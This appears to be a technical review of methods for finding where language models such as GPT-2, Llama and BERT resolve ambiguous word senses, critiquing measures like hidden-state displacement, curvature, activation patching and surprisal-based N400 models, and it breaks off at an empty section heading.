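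Lepori and colleagues took the 20 nouns in CoarseWSD-20 and wrote two cue sentences for each. A typical prompt is "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank." followed by a question asking whether the bank is a geographical feature. A second version asks whether it is a financial institution. The model had to answer both versions correctly, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Gemma 2 9B did very well until the researchers added unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, which sharply reduced its accuracy. They concentrated on prompts where it was right about half the time.

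Several measurements suggest that the question tokens stop taking in useful information from earlier tokens about halfway through the model's 42 layers. The logit lens at the last token began to distinguish correct from incorrect answers around layer 20. Blocking attention in groups of five layers changed accuracy only in the first half of the model, where blocking attention to the cue lowered it and blocking attention to the unrelated sentences raised it. Blocking attention to the cue also kept the question tokens from attending to it directly, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the cue acted through "bank".

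Patching the state at "bank" is more specific. The researchers tried four versions:

| Change to the state at "bank" | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Replace it with the state from a prompt without unrelated sentences | Clear improvement |
| Copy it from a late layer into an earlier one | Clear improvement |
| Do the same and hold it constant through the layers between | Similar improvement |
| Add a little random noise | Very small improvement |

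Copying a late state into an earlier layer adds no information the model hadn't already computed. If the copy corrects the answer, the model had computed the right information but too late, as the race explanation predicts. The third version rules out the possibility that "bank" benefited only from passing through the same layers twice.

The size of the improvement is harder to judge. Lepori and colleagues counted a pair of questions as corrected if any combination of layers worked, and the late-to-early copies had roughly 120 combinations. Reassuringly, adding random noise did much worse, even with about 200 tries. But the noise changed each number by only about 1% or 5%, far less than replacing the whole state. Copying in the late state of a different word would be a stricter comparison.

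Some errors may have occurred because the right sense never formed at "bank", rather than because it formed too late. The researchers also had the model describe the hidden state at "bank" in words after every second layer. For questions the model got wrong, the right sense was less likely to appear in any of these descriptions.

In all these prompts, the clue comes before "bank". If the prompt were "I see a bank. I am holding a fishing rod", the state at "bank" would contain no information about the fishing rod at any layer, so copying late states into earlier layers couldn't supply it. The model would have to combine the two words at the question tokens, or combine them at "rod" and pass the result to the question tokens. The second route could also depend on timing, because information from "bank" would have to reach "rod" before the question tokens attend to "rod".

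### The word's state and the final state

One simple way to look for late resolution is to compare the state at the ambiguous word with the state at the end of the sentence. Jin (2026) did this for GPT-2 in *RSD*, using sentence pairs from Word-in-Context. The method places all the states for one word on a triangle and describes each by its closeness to the three corners. Jin then tested whether same-sense pairs lay closer together than different-sense pairs. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each score below comes from the best layer.

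| Word | Pairs | Same-sense pairs | At the word | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| make | 40 | 25 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| break | 40 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| cover | 28 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| give | 40 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| play | 40 | 24 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| drive | 27 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| stay | 23 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

"Drive" and "stay" fit the idea that the sense emerges after the word, but they have only three and six same-sense pairs. With three same-sense and 24 different-sense pairs, an uninformative score would have a standard error of about 0.18, and choosing the best layer also inflates the score. Jin calls these results exploratory. The words with more balanced samples show no general gain at the end, and "give" and "break" scored higher at the word itself, before the model had processed the verb's object.

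A low score at the end of a sentence may also be weak evidence that the state lacks information about the word's sense, because the triangle reduces each state to two dimensions and the last token's state mostly serves to predict what comes next. Liu and colleagues found with Llama 2 that the final position can still hold a good deal of information about a word's meaning when the prompt asks for it.

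### Repeating the sentence

Repeating a sentence lets a causal model use a clue that comes after the ambiguous word, without removing the model's causal mask. In "The bank was muddy. The bank was muddy.", the second "bank" can attend to the first "muddy". Liu and colleagues used this method to raise Llama 2's accuracy on Word-in-Context.

In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) developed the method for representing whole texts and called the results echo embeddings. They ask the model to rewrite a sentence, supply the same sentence as the answer, and average the hidden states over the second copy.

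They also checked that the hidden states in the second copy reflect later words. Using Mistral 7B, they compared sentences that began identically and then either agreed or disagreed in meaning, and averaged the states over only the shared beginning. In the first copy these averages are identical, so they can't distinguish the sentences. In the second copy, the averages were usually closer for sentences that went on to agree in meaning. Using only the last token of a single copy was less reliable. It worked fairly well on similar sentences, but accuracy fell when the researchers added one random token at the end.

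Repetition is a fairer test than removing the mask, because every token still attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. Llama 3, which did so badly without its mask, improved slightly when BehnamGhader and colleagues repeated the text. But repetition also changes the task, because at the second "bank" the model can predict the next word by copying it from the first sentence, which depends less on working out what "bank" means. Finding a sense at the second "bank" also doesn't show where, or whether, the model would have settled it after reading the sentence once.

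Comparing the second "bank" across two sentences would also need an unambiguous control, such as "road" in the same sentences.

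## How far the hidden state moves from one token to the next

In "The bank was muddy", a causal model can't resolve "bank" before it reaches "muddy". A jump in the hidden state from "was" to "muddy" might therefore show where the model resolves the word. Looking for one would take a single run on one sentence, with no sense labels or intervention.

The quantity to watch is the displacement, the difference between the states of two neighbouring tokens at the same layer:

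d(t, l) = h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)

The hope is that a cue that settles a sense causes a larger displacement than a word that only adds detail. (*Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) uses "displacement" for something else, the change in one token's state from one layer to the next.)

### Length, direction and curvature

Researchers measure these steps in several ways. The formulas leave out the layer, which is the same throughout.

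| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Euclidean length | ‖d(t)‖ |
| Relative length | ‖d(t)‖ / ‖h(t−1)‖ |
| Cosine distance | 1 − cos(h(t), h(t−1)) |
| Curvature | angle between d(t) and d(t+1) |

The same step can be large by one measure and zero by another. Suppose three successive states are (3, 4), (6, 8) and (10, 5). The first step is (3, 4), with a length of 5 and a relative length of 1. But the first two states point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is 0. The second step is (4, −3), at a right angle to the first step, so the curvature is 90 degrees. Curvature involves three states, so its value at "muddy" also depends on the token after "muddy".

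A curvature of 0 degrees means a straight path, and 180 degrees means a complete reversal. If the three states were independent, the curvature would typically be 120 degrees. It would exceed 90 because the middle state ends one step and starts the next, so it enters the two steps with opposite signs. For independent states with the same total variance σ², the dot product of the steps averages −σ² and their squared lengths average 2σ², so the cosine is about −1/2.

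### What researchers have used steps for

Most work on how the hidden state moves between tokens is about prediction. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, borrowed from vision research the idea that a system can predict its next state more easily if its states follow a straighter path. They measured the average curvature of these paths for 8,408 sentences in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Curvature fell by on the order of 10 degrees from the first layer to the middle ones, then tended to rise again. An untrained copy of the model showed no such pattern. Larger models straightened their paths more. When GPT-2 XL continued a sentence from its first three tokens, its continuations followed straighter paths than the real ones.

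Even the straightened paths turn by well over 90 degrees at a typical token. Hosseini and Fedorenko also point out that they haven't shown that straightening causes better prediction. Training may favour information that changes slowly, which would straighten the path as a side effect.

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same straightening in Gemma 2 27B, mostly in layers 15 to 25. The straightening was weaker when they shuffled the tokens. In prompts made of question-and-answer examples, it appeared only in the parts that repeated a template. A word's curvature therefore depends on the kind of text around it. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also used brain scans to estimate curvature in people, in *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*.

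King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, related individual steps to the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. For each token in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, they averaged the three most recent angles between successive steps. The correlation between this average and entropy peaked at about 0.15 in the middle layers, so the average explained roughly 2% of the variance. Average step length had a weaker relationship with entropy, or one that appeared only in later layers.

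King and colleagues then moved single hidden states by a fifth of the length of the next step, in 300 random directions per token. Changes in curvature correlated with changes in entropy only when the movement stayed close to the directions of the sentence's own steps. They take this as evidence that curvature influences uncertainty. But moving a state along an earlier step also adds part of one neighbouring token's state and subtracts part of another's, which might make the model less certain for reasons unrelated to curvature.

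Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, go further and interpret the parts of a step. They take three positions s < r < t and draw a line from h(s) to h(t). The part of h(r) − h(s) along this line is signal, on their account, and the part at a right angle to it is noise. During fine-tuning they add a penalty for turning:

penalty = 1 − cos(h(t) − h(r), h(r) − h(s))

On a task of translating English into regular expressions (patterns for searching text), a small Llama model trained this way on a sixteenth of the examples matched ordinary fine-tuning on all of them, though it made 16 times as many passes over its examples. This shows that the penalty is useful in training, but not that sideways movement in an ordinary model is noise. If "muddy" shifts a model away from the lender sense of "bank", the path may well turn sharply there, and Huang and colleagues' scheme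 would count much of that turn as noise.

With ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty was about 1.4, close to the value of 1.5 for unrelated points, so the measured last-layer states behave more like separate points than like a path. The paper compares this result to erratic Brownian motion, but Brownian motion would give 1.0 because each step is independent of the last.

The closest test concerns grammatical ambiguity. In *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, Barenholtz (2026) fitted a straight line to GPT-2's hidden states for the three preceding words and measured how far the next state was from the line's prediction. In 24 sentences like "The horse raced past the barn fell", this extrapolation error was much larger at the disambiguating word than in versions with a marker that prevents the misreading. Barenholtz also tested plain displacement,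 using about 10,000 words of stories that 181 people had read word by word. When surprisal and extrapolation error were controlled for, people read slightly faster where GPT-2's displacement was larger. In Pythia, displacement and extrapolation error had effects in the same direction. Large displacement therefore doesn't consistently indicate reading difficulty, let alone that the model has resolved an ambiguity.

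None of these studies compared steps with labelled word senses, and no other published study seems to have done so. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) comes closest. It examines whether activations change when a sentence gains a word that disambiguates another word, with the same added word in a neutral sentence as the reference. It reports a change, especially in the middle layers, but compares sentences rather than neighbouring tokens.

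### Two tokens, not one changing state

Displacement is the difference between the hidden states of two consecutive tokens, such as "was" and "muddy". A causal transformer computes a separate state for each token, and the state at "was" does not change when "muddy" is added. Words like "step" and "path" suggest instead a single state that each token updates, as in an LSTM.

At layer 0, the difference doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence at all:

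d(t, 0) = e("muddy") − e("was")

At the embedding layer, the step from "was" to "muddy" is e(muddy) − e(was), where e is a token's embedding. (Models such as GPT-2 also add the difference between the two position vectors.) The embedding difference is the same in "The bank was muddy", "The road was muddy" and "Everything was muddy". Residual addition keeps it in the step at higher layers unless the model cancels it.

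Later layers bring a different problem. As depth increases, a state shifts from representing its own token towards predicting the next one, and *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) measures this change layer by layer. In an early layer, the step from "was" to "muddy" therefore mostly reflects the difference between the two words. In a late layer, it mostly reflects the difference between what might follow "was", such as an adjective, and what might follow "muddy", such as a comma or "and". Both differences would be large even if "bank" had only one meaning.

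### What else makes a step long

The squared length of a step depends on the lengths of both states as well as on the angle θ between them:

‖h(t) − h(t−1)‖² = ‖h(t)‖² + ‖h(t−1)‖² − 2 ‖h(t)‖ ‖h(t−1)‖ cos θ

If two consecutive hidden states both have length 10 and the angle between them is 60 degrees, the step from one to the other also has length 10. Doubling the length of h(t) at the same angle increases the step to √300, or about 17.3. Widening the angle to 120 degrees while keeping both lengths at 10 gives the same step length. A researcher therefore can't tell from step length alone whether h(t) is longer or points in a different direction.

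States tend to get longer with depth, so steps do too. If every state at layer 20 were five times as long as at layer 4, with the same angles, every step would also be five times as long, and the cue would seem to have more effect at layer 20. Relative length and cosine distance avoid this problem, but cosine distance is still affected by anisotropy, which also varies between layers.

Frequent words and punctuation can also cause large changes in the hidden state. In Barenholtz's stories, the words that were easy to predict but still landed far from the extrapolated line included many instances of "and", "as", "that" and "had". These words start a new phrase or clause and rarely settle the sense of an ambiguous word. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, measured the cosine distance between the hidden states of consecutive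 words in Qwen3 4B, after standardising each dimension within each story. This distance peaked at the first word of a new sentence. Part of that peak may come from the full stop, because they averaged its hidden state into that of the word before it.

Surprisal is another confound, and it peaked at the same place in He and colleagues' stories. "Muddy" is less predictable than "closed" in most sentences about banks, so a longer step at "muddy" could reflect how unexpected the word is. But Barenholtz's extrapolation error had almost no correlation with surprisal (0.04), so correcting for surprisal wouldn't remove the other influences on a step.

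The step also depends on the cue's position, even in models that don't add position vectors. A cue at position 40 can draw on 39 earlier tokens, compared with three for a cue at position 4, so the same word may produce different steps in short and long sentences.

Some steps between tokens come from the tokenizer rather than the sentence. If "marinated" is three tokens, there are two steps inside the word, and the step into "lamb" starts from the word's last token. Averaging the three tokens' states gives one step per word, but the step into "lamb" then starts from that average. How the tokenizer splits a text also affects the state. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) split the same programming prompts into tokens in different ways and compared the states at the last token in OLMo 2 7B, an open model with saved copies from training. The split shifted the state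 on average and made it more variable. During training, the average shift converged at every layer except the last, where it grew. Only a normalisation step separates the last layer from the one before, so even rescaling can create an apparent effect of depth.

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) splits each of the 1,000 most common English words into tokens in 50 ways and measures how far the hidden state for each split is from the state for the usual split, after scaling both to length 1. A researcher could use the same procedure to find out how much of a step could come from the way a word is split, but using only single-token cues is easier.

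### Massive activations and attention sinks

The largest steps usually involve the first token. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few entries in a few tokens' hidden states are thousands of times larger than the rest. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the largest is about 2,600, while the median size is 0.2. The step from the first token to the second is therefore about 2,600 long or more, whatever the words are. Judging by the sizes of their entries, ordinary states in this model are around 20 long, so a step between two of them can't be much longer than 40.

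These massive activations occur at different tokens in different models. In GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B, they appear only at the first token. In Llama 2 7B, they also appear at the first full stop or line break. In Mixtral 8x7B and several other models, they can appear at commas and at words such as "and" and "of". In "the bank of the river", the hidden state of such a model might take one enormous step from "bank" to "of" and another from "of" to "the", just before the cue "river".

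These values carry almost no information about the sentence. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in Llama 2 7B, its average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Accuracy didn't change when they replaced the same four with their averages over other texts, so the model depends on these values but uses them as constants.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain why the first token usually develops massive activations. They placed every vocabulary item at the start of a text, and over 98% of them developed these activations in each of seven Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. This moves its state towards a direction that one or two early feed-forward blocks amplify greatly. Residual addition carries the large values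 through the middle layers, until blocks near the end cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in early layers, with a similar result. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a single entry in the feed-forward block's input triggers the massive activations once it passes a threshold.

The same tokens usually serve as attention sinks, positions that receive attention that isn't useful elsewhere. After normalisation, states with massive activations all point in nearly the same direction, which makes their keys easy for a head to pick out in any text. But sinks don't require massive activations. In Sun, Canziani and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter models, adding a normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Their measure of sinks fell only from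 46.0% to 44.7%, and the model predicted text slightly better. A design choice that has little effect on what a model can do can therefore shrink its longest steps to about a seventh of their length.

Cosine distance removes the effect of vector length here, but not the effect of direction. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that the sink token's normalised state hardly changes after the early layers, while the other tokens' states gradually align with it. The cosine distance from the first token to the second would then shrink with depth in almost any sentence. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by putting neutral text before the test sentence and choosing cues that don't follow punctuation.

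### Comparing the same cue after an unambiguous word

An unambiguous word in place of "bank" is as useful a control here as it was for attribution scores, because most of the unwanted influences on a step come from the cue itself. The design needs four sentences. The subject is either "bank" or "road", and the last word is either "muddy", which settles the sense of "bank", or "nearby", which fits both of its senses. The sense effect is what "muddy" adds after "bank", compared with "nearby", minus what it adds after "road":

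D = [d(bank, muddy) − d(bank, nearby)] − [d(road, muddy) − d(road, nearby)]

Each d is the displacement at the last word. The table uses invented steps with only three entries:

| | "muddy" | "nearby" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bank was" | (12, 5, 1) | (3, 4, 0) | (9, 1, 1) |
| "The road was" | (13, 5, 0) | (4, 4, 0) | (9, 1, 0) |

After "bank", the raw step has a length of 13.04 at "muddy" and 5.00 at "nearby". Nearly the same difference appears after "road", where there is no ambiguity to resolve, so the first row alone doesn't show that "muddy" resolved the ambiguity of "bank". D is (0, 0, 1), with a length of 1.

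It's important to subtract the vectors before measuring any length. The lengths in the second row are 13.93 and 5.66, so subtracting lengths gives (13.04 − 5.00) − (13.93 − 5.66) = −0.23, which would suggest that "muddy" had slightly less effect after "bank". The change in the third entry is at a right angle to most of the step, so it hardly affects the length.

The subtraction also cancels the state at the previous token. "The bank was muddy" and "The bank was nearby" share their first three words, so a causal model has the same state at "was" in both. The same is true of the two sentences with "road". D therefore compares only the four states at the last position, and measures that hold the position fixed can make such comparisons without computing a displacement.

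The length of D will almost always be positive because "bank" and "road" differ in many ways, so it should be compared with a baseline, such as the same calculation with "path" in place of "bank". If "path" and "road" give a length of 0.9, a length of 1 for "bank" is weak evidence of an effect of sense. With many ambiguous words and several controls for each, a researcher could test whether D is reliably longer for the ambiguous words. The researcher could also check whether other cues to the river sense, such as "grassy", move the state in a similar direction after "bank", since an effect of sense should be similar across cues, unlike an accident of one word pair.

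Even then, the design can't separate sense from everything else that depends on the combination of noun and cue. "Muddy" is probably less expected after "bank" than after "road", because "bank" more often means the lender. The subtraction doesn't remove this difference in surprisal, and separating the part due to the sense from the rest takes a different method. A muddy riverbank is also a different thing from a muddy road, so the model may represent the two combinations differently without having resolved the sense of "bank". The neutral cue may also favor the lender sense, since people ask whether there is a bank nearby mostly when they need money.

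A D reliably different from zero would show that the states at "muddy" differ in a way that correlates with ambiguity, but not that later predictions depend on the difference. A D near zero would also be inconclusive, because the model might combine "bank" and "muddy" only at a later token.

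## Measuring a new token's effect while holding the measured position fixed

Comparing the hidden state at "was" with the one at "muddy" mixes the effect of the new word with the difference between the two words. A researcher can avoid this by reading the hidden state at the same token every time and changing only the text around it. Both states then start from the same embedding, so any difference between them comes from the context or from a shift in position. The researcher can rerun the model as the sentence grows, add the same ending to each version, or swap the cue and read a later word that both versions share.

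### Rerunning the model as the sentence grows

A bidirectional model such as BERT can process "The bank", then "The bank was", then "The bank was muddy", starting from scratch each time. The researcher saves the state at "bank" after each run. If h(t, l | n) is the state at position t when the model has seen n tokens, the effect of the nth token is

update(n) = 1 − cos(h(t, l | n), h(t, l | n−1))

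A large update at n = 4 means that "muddy" changed the state at "bank". In causal models such as GPT and Llama, every update after "bank" itself is exactly zero, so the measure is uninformative for them.

*When Only Time Will Tell* (Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen, 2024) calls this restart-incremental processing. It also compares each of a word's states with the first, to see how far the word's interpretation has moved, and with the last, to see how far it has yet to move.

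Their results for ordinary sentences show why the measure needs a baseline. In BERT's last layer, the next word changed a word's state by 0.34 to 0.39 on average, and the word after that changed it by only 0.09 to 0.12. A cue directly after an ambiguous word would therefore cause a large change in that word's state even if it did not help resolve the ambiguity.

Madureira and colleagues ran one experiment on 281 phrases like "This is the public service", where the second noun turns "public" from a noun into a modifier. The baseline had a comma in place of "service". The second noun changed the states of all the earlier words more than the comma did. The effect was largest at the first noun and strongest in the middle layers. In the last layer, the first noun's state moved by 0.41, which they compare with an average of 0.34 for baseline sentences. That average includes words such as "This"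 and "is", so the direct comparison with the comma is better evidence. But a noun also has more content than a comma, which could explain some of the difference. A fairer baseline would add a word with content that leaves "public" as a noun, as in "This is the public today".

They also tested garden-path sentences, which initially mislead readers. In "The professor noticed the grant gained more attention", "the grant" first looks like the thing noticed. Adding "that" after "noticed" prevents the misreading. For both versions, they measured how far the state at "noticed" was from its final value. At layer 9, where the effect was clearest, the versions differed while BERT was processing "the grant", and the difference almost vanished one token after "gained". When BERT processed that token, the state at the first verb moved by 0.15 on average, compared with 0.05 for words at the same distance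 in ordinary text. BERT therefore completed the revision one token after the word that made it necessary, so measuring only the update at "gained" would have missed part of it.

The case closest to word-sense ambiguity gave no clear result. "The food can" might continue with "stay here", where "can" is a verb, or with "is empty", where it is a container. Madureira and colleagues found it hard to separate the effect of resolving "can" from the effect any word has on its neighbour. They also warn that BERT learned from full sentences, so a fragment like "The bank was" is unusual input. Some of the update when "muddy" is added may therefore occur because the sentence is now complete.

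A further experiment used parsers, which link each word to the word it depends on, to test whether internal changes coincided with changes in output. Large shifts in the probabilities of the links nearly always coincided with a changed link, with correlations of 0.78 to 1.00. This is weak evidence that internal changes matter, because the parser chooses its links from those same probabilities.

Even a clean update at "bank" might only show that BERT copied "muddy" into the hidden state there, so this measure also needs "The road was muddy" as a control.

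### Following one token through a sentence

Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, keep the direction of each update as well as its size. They write the step as

D(tₙ) = tₙ − tₙ₋₁

which looks like the displacement between neighbouring tokens. But their text describes recomputing a single token's state as the sentence grows. For the second-to-last word, they also write out the two states they subtract, and both belong to that word, one with n−1 tokens of context and one with n. The method is therefore a version of the rerun measure.

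A small neural network was trained to distinguish garden-path sentences from disambiguated versions, using only the layer-to-layer changes in one token's hidden state in RoBERTa. The table shows its accuracy on held-out sentences from the same dataset and on a second dataset with longer sentences.

| Token | Same dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that RoBERTa puts before every text | 98.5% | 99.8% |
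| First word of the sentence | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| First word of the ambiguous stretch | 94.8% | 54.9% |
| Second-to-last word (a single step) | 59% | 50.9% |

The first word of a sentence is often just "The", so the high accuracy there suggests that the relevant information is spread throughout the sentence. The method did much worse on new data at the ambiguous stretch itself. Storer and Zimmerman attribute this to the difference in sentence length.

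When they shuffled the steps and retrained the network, accuracy fell to about 56%. They conclude that the order matters and suspect that the network detects a sharp turn where the sentence is reinterpreted. But many of the disambiguated versions contain an extra "that". The network could have learned to detect the step this word causes at a particular point, and shuffling would hide that too. Pairs like "The professor said the grant gained attention", with and without "that", would be a simple check, since neither version misleads the reader.

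Step size was much less informative. The total distance a token travelled did not differ significantly between garden-path sentences and their controls (p = 0.21). Two of the four measures that Storer and Zimmerman tested had p-values below 0.05 (0.02 and 0.03), but neither would remain significant after a standard correction for four tests.

They also applied the method to three senses of "run": running a program, running on a treadmill and running for office. A network trained on the steps of "run" identified the sense with about 85% accuracy. There are two problems with this result. The sense labels came from clustering RoBERTa's own states at the marker, although the researchers checked them by hand. The steps also add up to the difference between the word's first and last states:

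sum of all steps = final state − first state

A network could therefore predict the sense of "run" from its final state without using the states that led to it. Training a classifier on the final state alone would show whether the earlier states add any information.

Storer and Zimmerman point out that hidden states keep changing even when the added words are meaningless. When they placed "bank" among hundreds of random tokens, RoBERTa kept adjusting the word's state as they added more. A researcher could use the change caused by random tokens as a baseline for the effect of a real cue.

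They briefly compare RoBERTa with OLMo, where the similarity between garden-path and control sentences also dips and recovers, but at different points. They suggest that OLMo's larger states and different attention mechanism explain the mismatch. However, OLMo is a causal model, so later words can't change its state at an earlier word. If the curves follow one word, any dip after that word has been read must have another cause, such as a change in which sentences contribute to the average.

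### Adding the same ending to each prefix

A causal model can't revise the state at "bank", but it can process the same new token after different prefixes. To make even an unfinished prefix acceptable, the researcher can present it as a quotation:

- The note read "The bank" and then stopped.
- The note read "The bank was" and then stopped.
- The note read "The bank was muddy" and then stopped.

The researcher reads the state at "stopped" each time and measures the distance between successive versions. If e(n, l) is the state at "stopped" after a prefix of n tokens, the effect of token n is

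effect(n) = 1 − cos(e(n, l), e(n−1, l))

The embedding of "stopped" is the same in every version, and the model always predicts what follows that word. The ending must be tokenized the same way each time, which is worth checking because some tokenizers merge punctuation with neighbouring characters.

Each added word also moves "stopped" one position to the right. To see how much this shift matters, the researcher can add a word that doesn't help identify the sense of "bank", as in "The old bank was". If "old" changes the state at "stopped" as much as "muddy" does, the effect of "muddy" is not evidence of disambiguation.

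The state at "stopped" may also contain very little about "bank", because the model doesn't need the sense to predict a full stop. A question about the meaning of "bank" would be a more sensitive ending. Liu and colleagues used a prompt like this, requesting a word's meaning "in one word", although they compared whole sentences, not successive prefixes. But the question may itself cause the model to resolve the ambiguity, in which case the state at the ending may contain more about the sense than the model had resolved by the end of "muddy". Blocking the ending's attention to "bank" would help to show whether the model resolved the sense before the question or because of it, again with an unambiguous noun as a control.

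### Swapping the cue and reading a later word

The simplest comparison for a causal model uses two inputs that differ only in the cue word, such as "The bank was muddy, so we" and "The bank was closed, so we". If both cues have the same number of tokens, "we" has the same position and embedding in each input. The researcher measures the distance between the two hidden states at "we" after each layer, then repeats this at the comma and at "so". The distance is zero at layer 0, and its growth in later layers shows where information about the cue arrives.

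Measuring at "we" can detect a sense that the model resolves only after the cue, which a measurement at "muddy" would miss. But later words can attend directly to the cue, so the states at "we" would differ even if "bank" had only one meaning. The difference-of-differences design with "road" applies here too, measured at "we" instead of at the cue.

Madureira and colleagues used a similar comparison for GPT-2 and OPT, two causal models. They measured the distance between each word's state in "The professor noticed the grant gained more attention" and the same word's state when "that" is added after "noticed". They then subtracted the corresponding distance for a verb like "said", which doesn't mislead readers with or without "that". This controls for most of the effect of adding a word.

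The middle layers of GPT-2 still showed a difference after the subtraction, but in the last layer the distance was close to zero for both verbs. In OPT, the difference persisted. Madureira and colleagues conclude that the states GPT-2 uses for its predictions are practically the same in both versions, but this doesn't follow from the small distance, because anisotropy makes cosine distances in GPT-2's last layer small whatever the sentences mean. Comparing the predictions themselves would be a better test.

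### Measuring updates to model the brain

Psycholinguists have also measured how much a word changes an internal state, using this to explain the N400, a negative electrical potential that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a person reads or hears a word. The N400 is larger when the word fits its context badly, as in "I take my coffee with cream and dog".

One explanation is that the N400 reflects how much the word changes a person's representation of the sentence's meaning. The Sentence Gestalt model implements this idea in a recurrent network. Each word updates a single set of units, and training teaches the network to use them to answer questions about the event, such as who did what to whom. The size of the update is

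update(n) = Σ |aᵢ(n) − aᵢ(n−1)|, over all units i

where aᵢ(n) is the activation of unit i after word n. Unlike neighbouring token states in a transformer, these successive states are two versions of a single description of the event, so it makes sense to subtract them.

The original version learned a small artificial language, and its updates reproduced 16 known N400 effects. The sentence "For breakfast the eggs would only eat" is absurd but hardly increases the N400, and the network's update at "eat" was also small because the network still treated eggs as something people eat. A word can therefore be a problem to interpret even when the update is small.

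The size of an update also depends on how long the network has trained. During training, the extra update for words that didn't fit the sentence grew and then shrank, while the extra change in the network's answers kept growing. With more training, a smaller change in the internal state could produce a larger change in the answers.

Lopopolo and Rabovsky (2024), in *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400*, trained a larger version on about 8 million tokens of real text. They compared its updates with brain recordings from 24 people who read 205 sentences. They also trained a similar network to predict the next word and used it to calculate surprisal. The updates and surprisal each helped predict the N400 when the analysis accounted for the other. The correlation between them was only 0.16, so at least in these networks, how much a word changes the meaning is a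 different quantity from how unexpected the word is.

*Meaning in brains and machines* (2021) extended this approach to a large language model, which Madureira and colleagues identify as GPT-2. The model's updates reproduced several N400 effects but not all. Some of the mismatch could arise because measuring an update in GPT-2 requires comparing activations at different tokens.

Other researchers think that surprisal explains the N400 without a separate measure of meaning. In *Different kinds of cognitive plausibility*, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2021) used recordings from 44 people who read sentences such as "It's hard to admit when one is wrong", with "incorrect", "lonely" or "screened" as other endings. The N400 grew in that order, and GPT-2's surprisal predicted all the differences. An older recurrent model did not distinguish endings like "incorrect" from those like "lonely".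 Adding the similarity between the last word and its context improved the recurrent model's fit but not GPT-2's. In *Strong Prediction*, a later study with GPT-3, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024) again found that surprisal best explained the N400.

The disagreement is partly about what surprisal includes. Li and Futrell (2024), in *Decomposition of surprisal*, divide it between the N400 and a later response, the P600. They suggest that people first form a shallow interpretation that may replace an unexpected word with a similar, more likely one. Someone who reads "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing antidote" might at first take the last word as "anecdote". If x is the actual word and p₀ is the prediction before it arrives, the probability of interpreting it as w is

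p(w) ∝ p₀(w) · exp(−λ · d(w, x))

Here d measures how different the two words are in form and meaning, and λ sets how closely the reader attends to the actual word. Shallow surprisal is the KL divergence of p from p₀, and deep surprisal is the rest of the total.

Suppose the context gives "anecdote" a probability of 0.6 and "antidote" 0.001, and the exponential term is 0.01 for "anecdote", 1 for "antidote" and 0 for every other word. The shallow interpretation is then "anecdote" with probability 0.86 and "antidote" with probability 0.14. The total surprisal is 6.9 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), of which 1.0 is shallow and 5.9 is deep. On this account, "antidote" should cause a small N400 and a large P600.

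In three experiments with data from individual trials, shallow surprisal predicted the N400 every time, and deep surprisal predicted the P600 in two. Ordinary surprisal never predicted the P600. But Li and Futrell chose λ separately for each experiment, picking a value that reproduced the brain responses well, which makes the fit less impressive.

Their division concerns how people identify the new word, not how that word changes the meaning of an earlier one. A reader could identify "muddy" correctly and still have to decide what "bank" means.

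### Comparing predictions for the same slot

Researchers can also compare a model's predictions before and after a word. The obvious measure, the KL divergence between successive next-token distributions, compares predictions for different positions. After "The bank was", the model predicts the fourth word of the sentence, and after "The bank was muddy", it predicts the fifth.

The divergence is therefore large in almost any sentence. Suppose the model gives adjectives a probability of 0.95 and punctuation 0.05 after "was", and the reverse after "muddy". Treating each category as a single token, the KL divergence is

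0.95 · ln(0.95 / 0.05) + 0.05 · ln(0.05 / 0.95) = 2.65 nats

It would be the same for "The road was muddy" if the categories had the same probabilities there.

One remedy is to work out what the model predicted for the later slot before it saw "muddy". This means averaging over all the words that could have filled the earlier slot:

Q(next) = Σ P(w | "The bank was") · P(next | "The bank was" + w), over all tokens w

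The KL divergence of the prediction after "muddy" from Q now compares two predictions for the same position. An exact calculation requires one run for every token in the vocabulary, but a sample of likely words gives an estimate. The result still includes effects unrelated to "bank", such as "muddy" raising the probability of words that usually follow it.

Swapping the cue is cheaper. After "The bank was muddy, so we" and "The bank was closed, so we", the model predicts the same slot, so one KL divergence compares like with like. To remove the direct effect of the cues, the researcher can use a difference between two logits instead:

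M = logit("slipped") − logit("queued")

The researcher then subtracts the change in M after "road" from the change after "bank". Unlike KL divergence, M has a sign, so it also shows which continuation the cue favors.

### Separating belief change from surprisal

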